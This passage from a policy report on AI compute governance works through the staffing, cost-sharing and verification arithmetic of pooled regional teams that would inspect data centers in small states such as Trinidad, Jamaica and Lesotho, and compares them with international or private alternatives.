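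The team needs at least five inspectors, one for each discipline. If each state needed 21 days instead of 20, every discipline would need a second inspector. The region would also lose a discipline whenever an inspector fell ill. Adding a substitute for each inspector would bring the pool to ten and let the workload double before the team had to hire anyone else.

A small state on its own would leave most of the five specialist posts empty, because the specialists would be idle for almost nine days in ten. Pooling therefore helps mainly by allowing inspections to take place at all, and less by saving governments money on salaries.

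The saving also depends on how specialised the work is. If one person could do all five jobs, each state would need 100 days a year from that person. Six generalists could then replace the 30 specialists, and a pool of five would save only one post.

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) works on about this scale. It has ten members and delivered 568 days of oversight in 2024, while the six states in the example need 600 days before travel. PASO's 568 days are about three full-time inspectors' work, or nearly five if the figure excludes travel and travel adds 50%. PASO uses more than three people, presumably because three could not cover everything from runways to weather services.

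### Inspectors who stay at the site

Pooling saves far less if inspectors have to be present all the time, as an agreement might require during a large training run. Suppose two inspectors must be on duty every day at one site in each of the six states. Each site needs 730 inspector-days a year, or 4.06 posts, which a state acting alone rounds up to five. The six states would need 30 posts if they acted separately and 25 if they pooled, because their combined 4,380 inspector-days come to 24.3 posts.

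| Task in each of six states | Inspector-days per state | Separate posts | Pooled posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic visits in five disciplines | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Two inspectors on weekdays | 520 | 18 | 18 |
| Two inspectors every day | 730 | 30 | 25 |
| Two inspectors day and night, in three shifts | 2,190 | 78 | 73 |

Rounding up adds less than one post per state in each discipline, however heavy the workload, so six states can save at most five posts per discipline by pooling. Periodic visits involve five disciplines, so the states save 25 of the 30 posts. Constant presence needs only one kind of inspector here, so they save at most five posts, whether the total is 30 or 78.

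Even that small saving depends on the inspectors living near the sites, because the table includes travel only for periodic visits. If travel adds more than about 23 percent to the inspectors' time, a pool that keeps two people at each site every day needs more than 30 posts and costs more than separate staffing. Governments might still pay to rotate inspectors between countries, so that nobody spends years in the same building with the same managers.

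Watching the site remotely and visiting occasionally would be cheaper. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centers could receive continuous, anonymised reports on chip usage. In one proposal Belfield describes, randomly chosen chips would receive coded challenges. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the computation.

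Remote monitoring can create work as well as save it. Ansari notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. If each of the six states had one false alarm a month, and two inspectors spent three days on each alarm, that would take 432 inspector-days a year, almost half of the basic five-person pool's time.

### Announced and operating sites

Most of the biggest data centers reported in Africa and the Caribbean in 2026 are still only planned. Cassava Technologies' site in Cape Town is operating with more than 2,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). The company hopes to have 40,000 across Africa by 2030, which would take more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. The Cape Town site is already full, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Popa (2026) in *Cassava reportedly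 seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*.

A smaller South African project gives an idea of how the chips are arranged. Its backers announced more than 400 GPUs in more than 50 servers, or about eight per server (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*).

Trinidad and Tobago is closer to being a small state than South Africa is, and the sites proposed there are much larger. In July 2026 its government signed memorandums with American companies, the first such agreements with a Caribbean country according to *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies* (Gibbs, 2026). A consortium led by Hummingbird AI proposed a 150-megawatt data center, and another led by Ernst & Young proposed one of 300 megawatts. An energy specialist quoted in the Trinidad Guardian's *Driver questions power supply for proposed data centres* (2026) estimates that the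 two would raise the country's electricity use by 40 to 45 percent.

Neither site is certain to open. Hummingbird has said it can't build without engineering studies, environmental assessments and regulatory approval (Trinidad Guardian, *Hummingbird AI defends proposed T&T data centre project*, 2026). In November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas (Trinidad Guardian, *Trump's threat puts T&T data centre plans in doubt*, 2026).

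| Site | Status in 2026 | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cape Town, Cassava | Operating | More than 2,000 GPUs |
| South Africa, Stratos Lab and partners | Deployment announced in August | More than 400 GPUs |
| Trinidad, Hummingbird consortium | Memorandum signed | 150 megawatts |
| Trinidad, Ernst & Young consortium | Memorandum signed | 300 megawatts |

Announced data centers may be a poor guide to how many inspectors a regional team needs. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a data center at Olkaria, Kenya, that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt. The project did not go ahead, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), which also cites an estimate of just 30 megawatts for all the data centers operating in East Africa. A regional team that hired for the announced sites could have spent years paying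 inspectors for a data center that was never built.

### How site size affects the workload

A bigger site does not necessarily need a longer visit, because 59 random checks are enough to catch a site with 5 percent of its servers wrong, even if it has thousands. If two inspectors work together and spend half an hour on each server, they can test about 12 in a six-hour day and finish in five days. That uses ten of the 20 inspector-days assumed for server hardware and leaves ten for preparation, the report and a short follow-up visit.

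Inspectors save surprisingly little time at a site with only 50 servers. If two of those servers were wrong, inspectors would have to test 39 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. That would take a little over three days, so the number of sites can matter more to a team's workload than the number of chips.

But at Cassava's ratio of GPUs to power, a 300-megawatt data center would hold roughly 120,000 GPUs, and 5 percent of those would be 6,000, about three times as many as Cassava has in Cape Town. Such a site would have about 15,000 servers. To find a hidden group of 50 wrong ones, about as many as in the whole Stratos Lab project, the two inspectors would need to test about 900, which would take them 75 days, or 150 inspector-days.

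The number of inspectors needed depends on how the agreement defines a serious violation. If it sets a percentage, one inspector for server hardware could cover six states. If it sets a fixed number of chips, a single site in Trinidad could take up most of that inspector's year.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A team of five can be in only one place at a time. In the example, a full team spends 20 working days a year in each state and ten more travelling for each, so six states fill all 180 days. If a whistleblower in a second country reports hidden chips during a visit, the team has to split up or postpone one of the inspections. With ten inspectors it could send two full teams, but neither would then have substitutes.

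Independence rules also make ten a more realistic minimum than five. If nobody may inspect their own country, a team with only one server specialist would have none to send to that person's home state. Each discipline would therefore need two people of different nationalities.

A new inspector can't see an operator's secrets until the member states have accepted the inspector's security clearance, so a resignation could leave a gap of several months. Substitutes help only if they already have clearance and have visited enough sites to stay in practice.

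Equipment costs less than people, but a lack of it can still stop an inspection. Each travelling team needs its own testing tools, seals and secure computers, because it can't safely borrow them from the operator. The more advanced methods would also require devices that are still in development, and a small region would probably have to wait for a larger government to pay for that work.

A disaster at a regional office can also affect all its members at once. An earthquake hit Vanuatu, where PASO has its headquarters, in December 2024. PASO says it recovered, but a Caribbean team would face hurricanes every year. The team could keep copies of its records in another country and let its inspectors live in several different countries.

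The example also assumes that every state has the same amount of work, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that one state hosts every site and needs all 120 days in each discipline. It would have to hire five inspectors on its own, as many as the pool, and its neighbours would need none. It might still want a regional team because other countries would be more likely to believe the findings, but pooling would not save any posts.

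### Pay and cost-sharing

Customs analysts and building engineers get few offers from AI companies, so they would be much easier to hire than specialists in AI software, who may get many. If all five disciplines had the same pay scale, the team would have to overpay most of its staff or do without the people it most needed.

Suppose a post costs US$100,000 a year in three of the disciplines and US$350,000 in the other two, server hardware and AI software. These round numbers are illustrative, and real salaries could be higher. The annual wage bill would be $1 million for five inspectors, $2 million for ten, and $6 million for the 30 separate posts. Paying everyone the higher rate would raise the bill for ten to $3.5 million.

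High pay may not keep people for long if the funding is temporary. New Zealand's latest grant to the Pacific office lasts only two years, and few specialists would leave a permanent job at an AI company for a post funded for so short a time. An AI team might do better to hire people near the end of their careers, as the Pacific office does, or specialists on paid leave from universities. It could also train local engineers and require anyone who leaves within a few years to repay part of the cost, though a rich employer could pay it for them.

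Governments would also have to agree on who pays. The table divides the $2 million wage bill for ten inspectors among six states. One state hosts half the work, and the other five share the rest equally.

| Rule | State with half the work | Each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Payment by use | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Half equal, half by use | $667,000 | $267,000 |

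Splitting the cost equally would be hard to defend in a country with no large data center, since its taxpayers would be helping to regulate a neighbour's investors. Paying by use seems fairer, but it gives the main host a reason to ask for fewer inspections. Pacific governments made little use of surveillance checks even when the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) offered them free. Combining the two rules would weaken the incentive to ask for fewer inspections but not remove it, so the agreement would also need to set a minimum number of visits.

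Operators could pay instead, through a levy. allAfrica reports that renting an Nvidia H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32. At those prices, 2,000 H100s rented out all year would bring in between $128 million and $237 million, so a $2 million levy would take about 1 or 2 percent of revenue. Large customers probably pay less than the listed price and some chips will stand idle, so the actual share would be higher.

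A levy would be risky if one company paid most of it, because the inspectors' jobs would then depend on that company staying in the region, and its managers would know that. A reserve fund with a year's wages would let the team report a violation without fearing for next month's pay. Member states would probably have to provide that money before the first site opened.

### Alternatives to a regional team

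A small state that wants outsiders to check a data center could ask an international inspectorate, borrow staff from a neighbour or hire private auditors. Nobody has tried these options side by side for AI, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on other fields and on the incentives involved.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence | Local knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
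| Regional team | Permanent wages, split among a few members | Years to create, then days to reach a site | Moderate | Good |
| International inspectorate | Low for small states if rich members pay most | Probably slowest to create | Strongest | Weak at first |
| Neighbour's staff | Low, mainly travel and daily fees | Quick if the neighbour can spare them | Weak if the two compete for investment | Good |
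| Hired auditors | High per day, nothing between visits | Fastest | Depends on their other clients | Varies |

An international inspectorate would have the most credibility with distant countries, because few of its inspectors would come from states trying to attract the same investor. But it would be slow to set up. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centers only in the last of five phases, and warns that building such institutions may take years or decades.

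Borrowing staff could start much sooner, but only where a capable neighbour exists. Lesotho is a possible example. It signed a US$6.2 billion agreement in 2026 for hydropower and an AI data center, and construction is due to begin in 2029, according to O'Grady's *Lesotho secures major data centre and hydropower deal*. South Africa surrounds Lesotho and already has AI data centers, so its engineers could drive to the site.

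South Africa would need inspectors of its own before it could lend any to Lesotho, and those inspectors could have a conflict of interest. Lesotho wants to become a regional hub for AI infrastructure, and would then compete with the South African sites. A South African official who found a violation might seem to be protecting companies at home, and Lesotho's operator might not want that official to see its equipment. A government can also recall borrowed staff whenever it needs them, so Lesotho could not count on them during a crisis.

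Private auditors are the easiest option to start with because a government needs only a contract and the legal right to let them in. Six states could sign one contract and get much of the benefit of a pool without a treaty or an office. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the example's 900 days of work and travel would cost $1.8 million, slightly less than the $2 million for ten permanent inspectors. If the region needed only 300 days, the auditors would cost $600,000, but the cost of the ten inspectors would stay the same.

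An auditor with no stake in the result may be hard to find. Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest audit firms, leads the consortium behind the proposed 300-megawatt site in Trinidad. The government could hardly hire it to inspect that site, and its competitors for data center projects might object to its inspecting theirs. An auditor who hopes for more work from AI companies also has a reason to be lenient with them. The states could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor themselves and paying it from a common fund, instead of letting each operator pick and pay its own.

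Auditors also take their experience with them when the contract ends. The next firm would have to learn the sites for itself, whereas a permanent team could compare a hall with how it looked two years earlier. The states could keep some of that knowledge by owning the inspection records and requiring a handover.

### Whether a regional tier is necessary

The strongest objection to a regional team is that its member states would have too little work for it. Belfield argues that international rules for the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield expected the largest training run possible in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts. That is more than 16 times the power of the biggest site proposed in Trinidad. A global team could watch those companies wherever they build and send its scarce specialists where the risk is greatest.

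With so little work, a global pool would also be more efficient than regional teams. Suppose each state needs five inspector-days a year in each discipline instead of 20. Ten regional teams covering 60 states would still need one person per discipline each, or 50 inspectors in all. A single global body would need only 20, even if longer journeys doubled the time each inspection took. Each separate team has to round up to a whole inspector in every discipline, so merging ten regions reduces the number of inspectors needed, just as merging six states does.

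That advantage disappears as the work increases. At 20 days per state in each discipline, the ten regional teams still need 50 inspectors, because each team had spare time at the lower workload. The global body needs 70 because its inspectors make longer journeys. Including substitutes would narrow the gap, since a large body needs fewer of them in proportion to its staff.

The amount of inspection work depends largely on the threshold in the agreement. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. Cassava's Cape Town site might be large enough to matter at that scale, but the Stratos Lab project is not. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring any group of chips larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which would cover both. Under the higher threshold, a region of small states might have no operating sites to inspect, and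 a permanent team of ten would be hard to justify.

An international body might also have to repeat the regional team's inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency still reaches its own conclusions about Argentina and Brazil, although the two countries inspect each other. A small state could reasonably object to paying for a regional inspection that other countries would not accept as sufficient.

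These are good arguments against hiring ten regional inspectors now. But an international inspectorate would still need officials to work with in the countries it inspects. Before a visit, they have to collect the operator's figures, correct obvious mistakes and file the declaration. When the inspectors arrive, an official has to meet them, show the operator the legal basis for entry and call the police if the operator refuses to let them in. Afterwards, officials have to find the cause of any discrepancy, such as 600 chips missing from the declaration, and make sure the operator acts on the findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate, and its members still need national authorities.

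The Secure Chips Agreement proposed by Belfield would give governments a strong reason to have such people. A state could import the most advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its system for regulating AI. A small state that failed certification would lose its data center projects, much as an island can lose air routes over a poor aviation rating.

Sharing would also help with declarations, visits and follow-up, but this would take far fewer people than a regional inspectorate. If six states each needed 40 days of this help a year, they would need six officials if each hired its own, but only two if they shared, even with 50 percent added for travel. National ministries would still have to sign the declarations and enforce the law, but the shared officials could prepare the papers and guide those with the authority to act.

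Shared inspectors could begin work before any site opened. Jamaica's government is considering an AI data campus that could become the country's largest private investment. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness sheds light on AI infrastructure MOU* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the agreement with the investor "purely exploratory". A Jamaican authority will spend six months checking the investor, the project's feasibility and its environmental effects before the Cabinet decides. Officials in Trinidad also have to assess developers, one of which faced public questions because it had no website. Shared staff could check investors for both governments and draft a clause giving inspectors access to each site. Each government has the most power to insist on that clause while the developer still needs its approval.
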